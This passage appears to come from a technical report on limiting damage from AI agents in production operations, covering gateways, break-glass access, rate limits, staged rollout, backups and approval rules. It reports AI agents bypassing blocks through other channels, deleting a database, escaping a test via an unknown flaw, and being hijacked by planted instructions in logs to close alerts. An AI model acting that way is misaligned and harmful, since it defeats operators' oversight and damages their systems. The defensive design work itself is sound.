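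A gateway is still a better place for the permission than an agent that reads untrusted text. If the gateway is a small, fixed program, engineers can inspect it line by line, and the same facts produce the same decision. These advantages shrink if designers add a language model to interpret requests, since an attacker may then be able to influence the gateway through the wording of a request.

The gateway must also be the only way to make the change. Google's safe proxies ensure this at the receiving end. Microsoft's agent, by contrast, could sometimes get round a block by using another channel. Microsoft also found that an outside tool server could quietly expand what its tools did after the company had approved them, so a company has to check a tool again whenever it changes.

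Finally, the organisation has to control who can change the gateway. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI to help quadruple the volume of code changes, and some of those changes could be to Actus itself. Clark and Wilson's rule is that nobody may both certify a procedure and run it. This suggests that an agent that sends requests to the gateway should never be able to edit the gateway's checks or approve somebody else's edits to them. An agent that could do either would in effect hold every permission the gateway has.

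## How can damage be capped when approval is too slow or a check fails?

If a gateway waits for an engineer's approval, an outage continues until the engineer answers. Organisations therefore need a way to act without the usual approval and limits on the damage when an action turns out to be wrong.

A hasty repair can do more damage than waiting. In 2016, a bug in YouTube's caching system caused a 15-minute global outage. Engineers tried a risky way of shedding load, and it set off a cascading failure, in which one overloaded part of a system brings down others. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues conclude that the risk of a repair should match the severity of the outage. An engineer may sensibly skip the normal procedure when everything is already down, because there is little left to break, but not when a web page is only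 slow.

### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is named after fire alarms that people reach by breaking a pane of glass. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in the Google engineers' book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, defines it as a mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely. An organisation may need one because the authorisation system itself can fail. After a bad update, for example, it might refuse everybody, including the engineers who could fix it.

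Barrett and colleagues recommend that only a few people be able to use the mechanism, generally the reliability engineers responsible for the system. If it bypasses network security, it should work only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical locks. The organisation should monitor every use closely and test it regularly.

Google usually has the engineer's own team do the later review, which might happen at the team's weekly meeting and cover the past week's events. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone repeatedly opens a resource they don't need. If engineers keep using break-glass access for the same task, the normal tools probably lack a safe way to do it, and the team should build one.

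The record may not contain much to review, though. If break-glass access opens an interactive session on a server, the log records that the session began but little of what the engineer did in it. A knowledgeable insider can also get around many tools that record commands. And because broad emergency access often skips safety checks, a typing error can do more damage than usual.

Restricting emergency access too tightly also causes problems. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own security products, so a network-wide outage can lock out the engineers who need to repair it. Only a handful of people could use its emergency routes, which reached few tools. The company has since built backup routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

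Practice matters because people under stress handle unfamiliar tools badly. *Design for Recovery*, another chapter of Google's book, recommends making the emergency release system "simply be your regular push system turned up to maximum". Engineers then use the same system every day and change only its speed in an emergency.

### When an agent can break the glass

These safeguards assume that the user is a person who seldom needs them. A locked room does little to restrain a program, and limiting access to a few users offers less protection if one of them is an agent running in hundreds of copies. An agent could also run thousands of commands before a weekly review.

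Emergency access also has to stay rare. Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2021) write in *Google系统架构解密*, the Chinese edition of Google's book, that every emergency deployment must trigger an alert and a prompt audit. If there are too many emergency deployments, auditors may be unable to tell an attack from legitimate use. An agent could easily cause this problem by treating every refusal as an emergency. In most of the unintended actions that Anthropic described in October, Claude was blocked by a restriction and found a way around it. Emergency access would give such an agent another way around restrictions. An attacker who can write to the logs might also fake an emergency for the agent to find.

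One solution is to let the agent request emergency ("break-glass") access but not activate it. The agent prepares the command and pages an engineer, who decides whether to use that access. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google's agents must have identities that machines can distinguish from people's, so that agents never perform actions reserved for humans. Break-glass access is an obvious candidate for this restriction.

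If paging an engineer takes too long, the organisation can give the agent a narrow emergency permission instead of a complete bypass. For example, it might let the agent restore the previous version of one service, once, within the next hour. Barrett and colleagues suggest similar restrictions for people carrying out emergency rollbacks, such as connecting only to the relevant machines, using a computer without internet access, logging thoroughly, and having a colleague approve each command. All of these except the colleague's approval would work at an agent's speed.

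### What waiting costs

A simple rule helps to decide when an agent should act without approval. Let *c* be the cost of the outage per minute, *t* the number of minutes spent waiting for approval, and *L* the cost of an error. Let *q* be the chance that the agent makes an error that approval would have prevented. Acting alone costs less on average if

*qL* < *ct*

Suppose an outage costs $5,000 a minute and approval takes six minutes, so waiting costs $30,000. If the wrong repair would cost $2 million, the agent should act alone only if *q* is below 30,000 / 2,000,000, or 1.5%.

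The threshold depends heavily on the cost of an error. The last column below uses the 3/*n* bound to estimate how many independent, realistic, error-free trials would show that the agent meets the threshold.

| Cost of an error | Agent may act alone if *q* is below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Any rate | None |
| $200,000 | 15% | About 20 |
| $2 million | 1.5% | About 200 |
| $20 million | 0.15% | About 2,000 |
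| $200 million | 0.015% | About 20,000 |

*q* counts only the errors that the approver would catch, so it can be much lower than the agent's overall error rate. Suppose the approver catches 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that the testers caught in Anthropic's study. Then *q* stays below 1.5% until the agent is wrong about 11% of the time. The rule would let this agent act alone, at an average loss of up to $220,000 per incident, because waiting for approval would prevent so few of its errors. The company should improve the approval process or reduce the cost of an error before it relies on such an agent.

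The rule can also overstate the cost of waiting, because those six minutes matter only if the repair would have worked. If half of the agent's repairs do nothing and engineers keep investigating in the meantime, waiting costs about $15,000 on average, and the threshold falls to 0.75%.

### Losses that nobody can repair

The rule uses averages, so it relies on savings from many incidents to cover an occasional loss. Those savings can't cover a loss that puts the company out of business.

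Suppose a company is worth $100 million and would close if an agent destroyed its only copy of its customer records. With the same $30,000 cost of waiting, the agent may act alone under the rule if *q* is below 0.03%. At just under that rate, the company has about a 26% chance of losing everything over 1,000 incidents. Under the rule, saving $30 million through shorter outages is enough to justify that risk. An investor with small stakes in a hundred such companies might accept it, but the company's staff have much less reason to.

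Some of the loss also falls on people who have no say in the decision. If an agent publishes a hospital's patient records, the hospital may pay a fine, but the patients can't get their privacy back. A company that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low.

An action that could cause irreparable harm should need approval, however much harm the delay causes. But the delay can cause irreparable harm too. An intruder who is copying customer records, for example, can take more of them every minute the agent waits. The agent can often avoid this problem by choosing an action that people can reverse. It can isolate the affected machine immediately and ask before wiping it. If isolating the machine was a mistake, an engineer can reconnect it.

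When an action is hard to reverse, the organisation can try to reduce *L*. If a faulty change reaches only 1% of the servers before something stops it, a $2 million error might cost about $20,000. That is less than the cost of waiting, so the agent could act alone even if it were often wrong.

### The CrowdStrike update

The largest recent example of a faulty change that wasn't stopped in time came from security software and involved no AI agents. CrowdStrike's Falcon protects companies' computers from attackers. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it can see and block malicious programs. It starts while the computer is still booting, because some malware does too. Falcon therefore had a dangerous permission on millions of machines, and needed it to do its job.

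At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a routine update describing new attack techniques for Falcon to detect. Computers that received it crashed. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

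CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that contained matching criteria for 21 input values when Falcon's code supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon did not need to read it. The July update required a specific value. Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, into memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. An automated validator had checked the update beforehand, but it was also written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values.

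CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the company's reasons for confidence, which were a stress test in March, trust in the validator and four earlier successful updates of the same type. Those updates could not have revealed the fault, because none of them used the 21st value. Even if they had been a fair sample, four successes would rule out only failure rates above about 53%, with 95% confidence.

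CrowdStrike already released new versions of its Falcon program in stages, starting with its own computers. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the updates describing new attacks skipped these stages, because the company designed them to respond quickly to new threats.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, note that installing the fix required direct access to each affected computer. Using internet scans, they detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals that day. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. Most of the hospital services whose recovery they timed were back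 within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The internet scans can't show whether any patient was harmed.

Several of CrowdStrike's fixes address this fault. The company now checks the number of inputs when it builds the software, and Falcon checks the length of the list before reading from it. New tests use a specific value in every field. These changes would do little against a different mistake that nobody has thought of.

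CrowdStrike also made more general fixes. It now sends each update first to a small test group, called a canary, and then to successively larger groups, called rings. It gathers data between stages and withdraws the update if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install updates. The company also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code. Microsoft (2025) now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results.

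### Staged rollout

Brooker (2022) explains that staged rollout limits how far the damage from a faulty change spreads, but only if engineers leave enough time between stages and watch for trouble. It does not make a faulty change less likely. The CrowdStrike fault would have been easy to catch this way, because computers crashed soon after receiving the update. A first stage covering 1% of the affected machines would have reached about 85,000 computers. A change that slowly corrupts records is harder to catch, since it might pass every stage before anyone notices.

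The stages also have to cover every type of change. More than a year after the CrowdStrike failure, Cloudflare had two large outages because it released software gradually but sent configuration changes across its network almost instantly. InfoQ (2026) reports that the first, on 18 November 2025, disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. The second, on 5 December, affected roughly 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

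Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually, and software reverses a change if monitoring detects a problem. If a program can't read its new configuration, it keeps using the old one. In one major system, changes go first to customers on the free plan. A company could send an agent's changes through the same stages as everyone else's, even when the agent changes only one setting.

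Gradual rollout hurts security responders most. If a new blocking rule reaches 1% of laptops first, an intruder can keep working on the other 99%. Joyner and colleagues acknowledge that a quick rollout is more likely to beat attackers but leaves less time for testing. They suggest building a release system as fast as anyone might ever need, then limiting its speed with a separate policy. An engineer can then raise the limit during an attack. An agent should not be able to raise it, or the limit offers no protection against the agent.

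### Rate limits and emergency stops

A rate limit caps damage at the permitted rate multiplied by the time until somebody intervenes. If an agent can change at most ten servers a minute and engineers take half an hour to notice a fault and stop the agent, it can damage at most 300 servers.

A separate program should limit how quickly an agent can make changes. Barrett and colleagues describe a central rate limiter that must issue a signed token for each server before automation can change it. Engineers write the limiter independently of the automation, so a bug in the automation is unlikely to affect the limiter too. The limiter can also control restarts and software updates.

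An automatic stop, or circuit breaker, halts an agent when a measurement crosses a set threshold, for example when errors suddenly rise. Google requires circuit breakers for agents that work on production, partly to prevent runaway loops. Circuit breakers can react much faster than a person, but only to harm that shows up in a measurement, and deleting the wrong old records may not cause any errors.

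People also need a way to stop risky changes. Walcer and colleagues recommend a "Big Red Button", a simple action that halts or reverses a change, and advise engineers to identify it before they begin. A Google engineer once narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a change could spread from it.

Google has built more reliable controls for its agents. Engineers can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw agents' right to act without approval across the whole company. Withdrawing that right is the least disruptive option because agents can still investigate and propose repairs.

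A person can't press a stop button fast enough to prevent a nine-second deletion. The button is more useful against an agent that makes a long series of changes, but stopping halfway through a database migration can leave the tables in a state that neither the old software nor the new can use. Designers therefore have to divide long actions into steps that are safe to stop between.

Pausing the agents also stops their useful repairs, so people have to take over. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written manual procedures with clear triggers, such as an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. Companies should keep the procedures somewhere that doesn't depend on the agents' own systems. Staff should talk through them every quarter and carry them out in a test environment twice a year.

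Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve "unscalable manual intervention skills" artificially and want engineers to design safeguards for agents instead. This may make sense for routine repairs at Google's scale. But a company that has stopped all its agents during an outage needs engineers who can still restart a service and drain a cell, so the emergency stop is much less useful without drills in those skills.

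### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Delayed deletion hides data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard. Deletions through its API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately, and the agent used the API. Abdelwahab reports that deletions through the API now have the 48-hour delay too.

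Delaying a deletion by two days costs little more than the extra storage, and the agent can keep working. The delay also makes later review much more useful, because a reviewer who finds a bad deletion the next morning can still reverse it. Customers keep their data, though they may lose service until the deletion is reversed.

Delaying permanent deletion only helps if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. A missing production database causes errors within seconds, but the retailer in the earlier example might not miss its 900 lawsuit records until a lawyer asks for them. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends before most staff return on Monday. The agent also must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the bin.

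Railway's delay covers things that customers delete through Railway, such as storage volumes. An agent that logs in to the database directly could still delete all the rows or set every customer's balance to zero. To recover, the company would need an older copy of the data.

The agent should have no control over that copy. Joyner and colleagues say that backups need the same protection against tampering as the original data, because a malicious insider could alter a backup and then force the company to restore it. Digital signatures can reveal the change, but only if the restoring software checks them and few people can sign. Backups are safest under a separate account that neither the agent nor its operator controls.

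Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has delayed the deletion of backups as well. It keeps its own off-site copies even for customers who have not set up backups.

A backup restores only what existed when somebody made it. If a shop backs up its database at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the shop loses 15 hours of orders. Restoring a large database can also be slow. Joyner and colleagues recommend dividing data into parts that engineers can check and restore separately, since restoring a damaged 0.01% is much faster than restoring everything. They also point out that routinely moving data between machines helps test recovery, because both use much of the same software.

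Restoring a backup can undo deletions that the company wanted. If the retailer restores last month's backup, it also brings back records that its policy or the law required it to delete, so it has to run the purge again.

### Which harms can people undo?

Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes, but some hospital services stayed down for days. When an organisation decides which actions an agent may take without approval, it should therefore consider what damage would remain after the best possible repair.

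| Harmful action | Can people undo it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a healthy service | Yes, usually within minutes | Requests that failed during the restart |
| Isolating the wrong laptop | Yes, by reconnecting it | Lost working time |
| Rolling back a security patch | Yes, by reinstalling it | Any break-in while it was missing |
| Deleting a database | Only from a copy the agent could not reach | Changes made since the copy |
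| Wiping a laptop | Partly, by setting it up again | Loss of files stored nowhere else |
| Leaking a password | No, but they can replace it | Anything an intruder did before the change |
| Leaking medical records | No | The whole loss of privacy |

A rate limit reduces the damage from a leak if it covers reading as well as writing. An agent that can open only 100 customer records an hour can't leak a million of them overnight. Delayed deletion and backups don't help against leaks, and backups slightly increase the risk because each one is another copy that somebody could steal.

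An agent may need only read access to leak data. Companies often treat this access as safe, which it is for deletions and outages. In an example classification, Barrett and colleagues rate reading sensitive data as a medium to high risk and changing it as a medium risk. If a company lets an agent read everything and restricts only its changes, it may have no cap on leaks, which are the hardest harm to reverse.

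## What mix of safeguards suits each job?

Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Amazon have published ways of combining these safeguards. Each puts some check outside the agent so that a bad decision by the model does not automatically change production. They differ most on which changes also need a person's approval.

### When four companies require approval

Microsoft's engineers assume that an agent will eventually do anything its environment permits. They expect better models to make fewer mistakes but not to reduce the damage from each one, so they rely on controls the agent cannot reach. They currently require a person to approve every change, but would rather reserve human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

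Google's gateway is also outside the agent's reach, but AI Operator already repairs minor incidents on its own. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give an agent more autonomy as evidence of its reliability grows. They want agents to take over routine faults, such as a local shortage of capacity, and leave unfamiliar ones to engineers.

Anthropic uses a language model to judge most of an agent's risky actions and involves the user only after the model has repeatedly blocked the agent. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production. Anthropic designed this system for a coding tool, whose users are often at the keyboard and can usually undo a bad edit.

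After the Kiro outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. It has not said whether a colleague reviews each change or only the decision to grant an engineer access. If it is only the decision, an agent using that engineer's access could run any number of commands after a single review. Amazon's cloud business does specify that a person must approve each change made by AWS DevOps Agent, a product that investigates and repairs faults in customers' systems.

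Two example actions show where the companies differ:

| System | Restart a faulty server | Delete a production database |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's production rule for Azure SRE Agent | A person approves | Blocked |
| Google's AI Operator | Runs alone in a minor incident if the gateway's checks pass | Not published |
| Anthropic's auto mode | The classifier decides | The classifier decides, and Anthropic recommends human review |
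| AWS DevOps Agent | A person approves, if AWS supports the action | Refused, even with approval |

None of the companies recommends letting an agent delete a production database unsupervised. They disagree about the restart, which people can reverse in minutes.

The companies disagree partly because they know different amounts about the systems involved. Google built the servers, the load balancer and the gateway, so it can check spare capacity before acting. Microsoft and AWS sell agents to customers whose systems they know much less about, so they have good reason to ask the customer first.

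The value of Microsoft's rule also depends on how many bad actions an approver would stop. If on-call administrators did no better than Anthropic's testers, the rule would delay every repair and prevent few mistakes. None of the four companies has published a measurement of how many bad actions such administrators stop.

The companies also differ on who decides when a person is needed. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partner agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide this in advance. Microsoft's rule clearly fits this advice. Anthropic's classifier fits it less well because, although separate from the agent, it is itself a language model.

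Microsoft is building a guard that scores the risk of each action. If the guard reduced everything to one score, it would have the weakness that *Right-to-Act* identified. Microsoft says the guard will stop an action for review when there isn't enough evidence, which avoids the problem if this check is separate from the score.

The three designs below borrow from all four companies. In the tables, "documented" means a named company or agency has published the rule, and "inferred" means the rule follows from evidence about similar cases.

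### A design for reliability work

A reliability agent is the best suited of the three to acting alone, within limits, because it has to work quickly and people can reverse many of its repairs.

| Action | Treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading charts, logs and recent changes | Alone | Documented by Microsoft and Google |
| Repairing a minor incident | Alone, after a blocking check by the gateway | Documented by Google |
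| Limiting those repairs to ones people can reverse in minutes | Enforced by the gateway | Inferred |
| Draining a cell at peak traffic | A person approves | Documented by Google for high-risk requests |
| Any repair when a safety check fails or gives no answer | Stop and ask a person | Documented by ASD and its partners |
| Rolling back a version that contains a security patch | A person approves | Inferred |
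| Switching off security updates | Barred | Inferred |
| Deleting databases or storage volumes | Barred | Documented by Microsoft and AWS |
| Changing the agent's own permissions | Barred | Documented by ASD and its partners |
| Changing the gateway | Barred | Inferred |

The ban on switching off security updates addresses a risk described by ASD and its partners, that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable the updates to avoid restarting machines. Service would look better for months, so a check of only errors and capacity would miss the problem.

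AWS DevOps Agent, for example, enforces several of these limits together. Until 25 August 2026, the agent could only investigate. AWS then let customers switch on write actions. The standard permissions policy for those actions, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, allows nearly everything except services that manage identities, credentials and accounts.

The agent never uses all of these permissions at once. Takayama (2026) explains in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* that they are an upper limit. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources it affects. AWS's technical reference *ApprovalAction* describes an identifier that ties each decision to one paused request. The agent can request only actions on a list that AWS maintains.

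The agent refuses some actions whatever the operator says. It will not delete servers, tables or storage, which AWS expects operators to do themselves with their own credentials. It also will not change the boundaries that constrain it, or give a new server or program a role that might carry wider powers.

Takayama tested the agent by deleting a firewall rule that an application needed to reach its database. The agent produced a repair plan but could not carry it out, because adding a firewall rule was not on the list. In a second test, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, added the route and restored the application. A company using this agent still needs somebody who can make the repairs that AWS leaves off the list.

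Azure SRE Agent relies more on user roles. Microsoft separates users who may request an action from administrators who may approve it. In its example, a junior engineer asks the agent to fix a faulty setting, the agent drafts a plan, and a manager approves it. Microsoft suggests giving first responders the role that cannot approve actions, so a company that follows this advice needs an administrator available at all hours as well as the engineer on call.

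This arrangement is weaker than a two-person rule when the administrator makes the request, because the same person can also approve it. A company that wants two people involved in a serious change has to require the second one itself.

Each response plan sets out how the agent handles a type of incident, and customers can choose for each plan whether the agent needs approval before it acts. A company could therefore let the agent restart a particular service on its own but require approval for everything else. That is a much safer way to begin than making the whole agent autonomous.

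Teams also share these agents, which creates a risk that approval alone won't remove. Microsoft's engineers warn that a user with few permissions could teach the agent something it later applies in an administrator's session. They use the user's role to determine which memory the agent can change and which tools it receives.

### A design for security response

Security response needs the most speed, because an intruder keeps working while the agent waits. The agent often administers the tools that would reveal its own misbehaviour, and reads text that attackers wrote.

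A responder's agent may need to close alerts, adjust the rules that raise them, and pause protection that is blocking legitimate software on a laptop. If it can do this on every machine, including the one it runs on, a hijacked agent could close the alert about itself.

ASD and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having software hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. They also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with system records. AWS keeps a journal of every reasoning step and action its DevOps Agent takes, and the agent cannot alter the journal's entries afterwards.

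A protected journal helps only if somebody reads it. If its alerts go into a queue that the agent manages, the agent can still close them. The company should therefore monitor the agent from a separate account, send the alerts to different staff, and exclude the agent's machine from the devices the agent manages.

Even a well-separated monitor is software with flaws, and a security agent may be good at finding them. ASD (2026) describes the July incident in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during a test. They got onto the internet partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted internally. The incident shows that a barrier can fail even when its owner knows of no flaw in it. We can't tell from it how often a deployed agent would exploit such a flaw, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

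Untrusted text is harder to deal with. AWS notes that its agent reads logs and resource tags (labels that customers attach to their systems), and that people who can edit these could plant instructions in them. AWS tells customers to make sure connected data sources are trustworthy, but that isn't possible for a security responder's agent.

Dividing the work limits what a planted instruction can achieve. ASD and its partners suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The reader could examine the email and fill in a short form naming a machine and a proposed action. A fixed program would look up the machine, confirm that a second source had raised an alert about it, and isolate it. The attacker could influence the form but not use it to run an arbitrary command.

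The attacker could still misuse permitted actions, including automatic isolation. Suppose a company has 20,000 laptops and somebody fakes evidence of an infection on all of them. An agent without a limit could disconnect every laptop. With a cap of 20 laptops an hour, it could disconnect at most 160 in an eight-hour night. The cap would also slow the response to a real outbreak, so reaching it should page a person who can raise it.

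An attacker may gain more by persuading the agent to ignore an intrusion than by getting it to run a dangerous command. The attacker might plant a note that describes the intrusion as an authorised test and tells the agent to close the alert. A gateway that checks only changes to production would miss this, so closing alerts needs its own controls, even though the task seems administrative.

| Action | Treatment | Basis |
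|---|---|---|
| Reading alerts, emails and logs | Alone, in a component that cannot act | The split is documented by ASD and its partners |
| Isolating a laptop or disabling an ordinary account | Alone, after a blocking check and up to an hourly cap | Inferred |
| Closing a minor alert | Alone, with a person reading a random sample | Inferred |
| Closing a serious alert | A person approves | Inferred |
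| Isolating a critical server or disabling an administrator's account | A person approves | Documented by ASD and its partners for high-impact actions |
| Sending a blocking rule to every device | A person approves, then staged rollout | Staging documented by CrowdStrike, approval inferred |
| Wiping a device | Two people approve | Inferred from the federal two-person control |
| Editing logs | Barred | Documented by ASD and its partners |
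| Changing the monitoring of the agent itself | Barred | Inferred |

Once a device is isolated, wiping it can wait until two people approve. If Stryker's management system had required this for every way of issuing the wipe command, the attackers would have needed to control a second approver. Creating an administrator should also require two approvals, since an attacker with one account could otherwise create the second approver.

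Official advice is more cautious than this design. ASD's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026) suggests using AI, with controls and human supervision, to help analyse the logs of internet-facing services. An organisation that follows this advice closely would let the agent investigate but leave even isolating a laptop to a person. That is a sensible starting point for a team with somebody on duty all night. A team without overnight cover has to weigh the mistakes the agent might make against the harm an intruder could do in the hours before anyone responds.

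### A design for database administration

Database administrators have long been able to read customers' names in the tables they manage, though they seldom need to do so to keep those tables fast and backed up. Two established products separate the power to maintain a table from the power to read it, and both could be useful with agents.

With Always Encrypted, a feature of Microsoft's SQL Server database, an application encrypts chosen columns before sending the data to the database. The company using it keeps the keys where the database administrator cannot reach them. The administrator can back up the table or move it to another server, but sees only scrambled values in those columns.

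This would prevent an agent from leaking names it cannot read and from following instructions that an attacker had typed into an encrypted comment field. The second benefit is an inference, since Microsoft designed the feature for secrecy, not to stop prompt injection.

Encryption limits what the database can do with the data. In its basic form, Always Encrypted lets the database test whether two values are equal only if the company chooses a method that encrypts the same value the same way every time. That method reveals which rows match, so somebody might guess the values in a column with few possibilities, such as blood type. Comparing dates or searching for part of a name requires a secure enclave, an additional protected area of the server's memory.

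The retailer that has to purge old customer records could encrypt names and addresses but leave the date of last activity readable, so that the agent could find records older than seven years without learning whose they were.

Always Encrypted doesn't prevent the purge from going wrong, because a database can delete a row without decrypting it. An administrator can also damage data without reading it, for example by copying one employee's encrypted salary into another employee's row. And if the agent can reach the keys or change the application that uses them, it can read the data.

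Oracle Database Vault restricts access inside the database. A company places sensitive tables in a protected group called a realm. An administrator who can normally read any table cannot read those in the realm unless a security officer adds that administrator to it. The product can also block commands, such as one that drops a table, or allow them only under set conditions. It puts different people in charge of security rules, user accounts and everyday administration.

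This guards against some destruction as well as reading, but it has gaps. The product does not encrypt the data, so anyone who controls the server it runs on can copy or delete the database's files. Whoever manages the realms can open them. And an agent that has to purge rows from a protected table needs permission to delete them, so the 900 records in the lawsuit are no safer than before.

A company therefore needs these products together with the certified purge procedure, nightly limit and separate backups described earlier. A migration or a purge can usually wait until morning, so the loss from waiting, *ct* in the earlier rule, is close to zero. Requiring approval is then worthwhile even if the agent seldom errs, provided the approver catches some of its mistakes.

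| Action | Treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing slow or failed queries | Alone, with read-only access | Documented by Zhu and colleagues |
| Restoring a backup to a separate copy to test it | Alone | Inferred |
| Adding an index, a structure that speeds up searches | Alone, after a blocking check of load and disk space | Inferred |
| Running the certified purge | Alone, within a nightly limit and with delayed deletion | Inferred |
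| Running a migration that removes or rewrites data | A person approves after a trial on a copy | Inferred |
| Restoring a backup over the live database | A person approves | Inferred |
| Dropping a production database or deleting its backups | Barred | Documented by Microsoft and AWS for deletions generally |
| Reading or replacing encryption keys | Barred | Inferred from how Always Encrypted separates roles |

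Most of this table is inference, because less has been published about how database agents are used in practice than about reliability agents. The system that Zhu and colleagues put into production never changes the data. A company that lets an agent run migrations is going further than that system does and should expect to find problems that nobody has described.

### The three designs compared

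All the entries below are judgements based on the three designs.

| Job | Speed needed | Reversibility | Main safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Minutes | High for restarts and drains, low for deletions | A gateway that checks each repair | A plausible repair that makes the outage worse |
| Security response | Seconds to minutes | High for isolation, low for wiping, none for leaks | Separation of the agent that reads from the program that acts, with outside monitoring | An attacker who persuades the agent to ignore an intrusion |
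| Database administration | Hours, except in an outage | Depends on copies the agent cannot reach | Certified procedures and separate backups | Slow corruption or wrong deletions that nobody notices in time |

A company should choose the best-behaved model it can get, even though the model's alignment is not the main safeguard in any row. A better-behaved model makes fewer bad requests that the other safeguards have to catch.

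### Evidence to demand before widening autonomy

An organisation should widen an agent's autonomy for one type of action at a time, because an overall success rate can hide one dangerous weakness among thousands of easy successes.

Google's method is the most detailed of the four. Papapanagiotou and colleagues test agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents. A model grades the agent's investigation, and fixed rules compare its final repair with the one human experts recorded as correct. To collect those records, the system suggests a description of the repair when an engineer closes an incident, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects it.

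This saves a lot of work, but approval fatigue could introduce errors into the evidence. A tired engineer may accept a slightly wrong description, and the agent's score will then depend partly on that mistake. An organisation that copies the method should have somebody check a sample of these records from scratch.

The organisation should also count harmful proposals separately, including those that an approver or the gateway stopped. If it only measures how often an agent matches the experts, a useless restart and draining the last healthy cell each count as one failure, although only the second does harm.

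Live experience accumulates slowly. By the 3/*n* bound, an agent must make 300 proposals, none of them harmful, to show that fewer than 1% are harmful. That would take ten months at a company with 30 suitable incidents a month. If the company's supplier changed the model every two months, each version would handle only 60 incidents, enough to show that fewer than 5% of its proposals are harmful. Replaying recorded incidents is much faster, but a recording cannot show how the system would have responded to a repair that nobody tried.

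Near misses can also help show whether an agent is ready for more access. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends setting criteria for them in advance. If the gateway blocked an agent's three attempts to delete a database last month, the agent is not ready, even though no customer noticed.

Before giving an agent more autonomy, an organisation should ask for evidence of the following. The first and third items draw on published recommendations, and the others are inferred.

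1. Testers tried to produce each barred effect through every available tool, and failed. Microsoft's engineers ask this of their own system because they found such a bypass.
2. Staff and automated reviewers caught planted harmful requests at a known rate, under the workload they normally face.
3. The agent stopped when testers removed or delayed the evidence it needed.
4. Staff restored the affected system from copies the agent could not reach, and timed how long it took.
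5. A written rule returns the agent to human approval after a harmful action, and whenever its model or tools change significantly.

For the first item, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI only where an action outside the test could not harm critical systems. The July incident at OpenAI, in which the test caused the break-in, is a good reason to take this limit seriously.

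### What governments currently advise

On 1 May 2026, ASD and five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published the main international guidance (CISA, 2026). The guidance lists system resets, connections out of the network and the deletion of critical records as actions that may need human approval. Google lets an agent repair minor incidents alone, which goes further than a cautious reading of the guidance would allow.

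The agencies want organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and, until standards mature, to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In July, ASD described agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and advised starting with lower-risk uses, then expanding autonomy as assurance improves. In August, ASD (2026) repeated the low-risk limit in advice to individuals. This guidance supports a gradual approach but does not include a test for deciding when an agent is ready to administer a production database.

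The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary. It mainly addresses companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. It covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies advise designers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, to build ways to stop agents quickly, and to secure the monitors as well as the agents.

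Their definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so it excludes harm caused by planted instructions. A security team that counted only control incidents would miss the hijackings it has most reason to fear, so it should record both.

More detailed American standards are unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the federal control catalogue to AI. (An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) As of 20 October, NIST still listed the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposed. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and their remedies, with comments open until 18 December. NIST is also publishing a series of articles on agent identity,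 including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Until the agent overlays are finished, an organisation that wants to apply the federal catalogue must decide for itself how controls such as dual authorization should apply to an agent.
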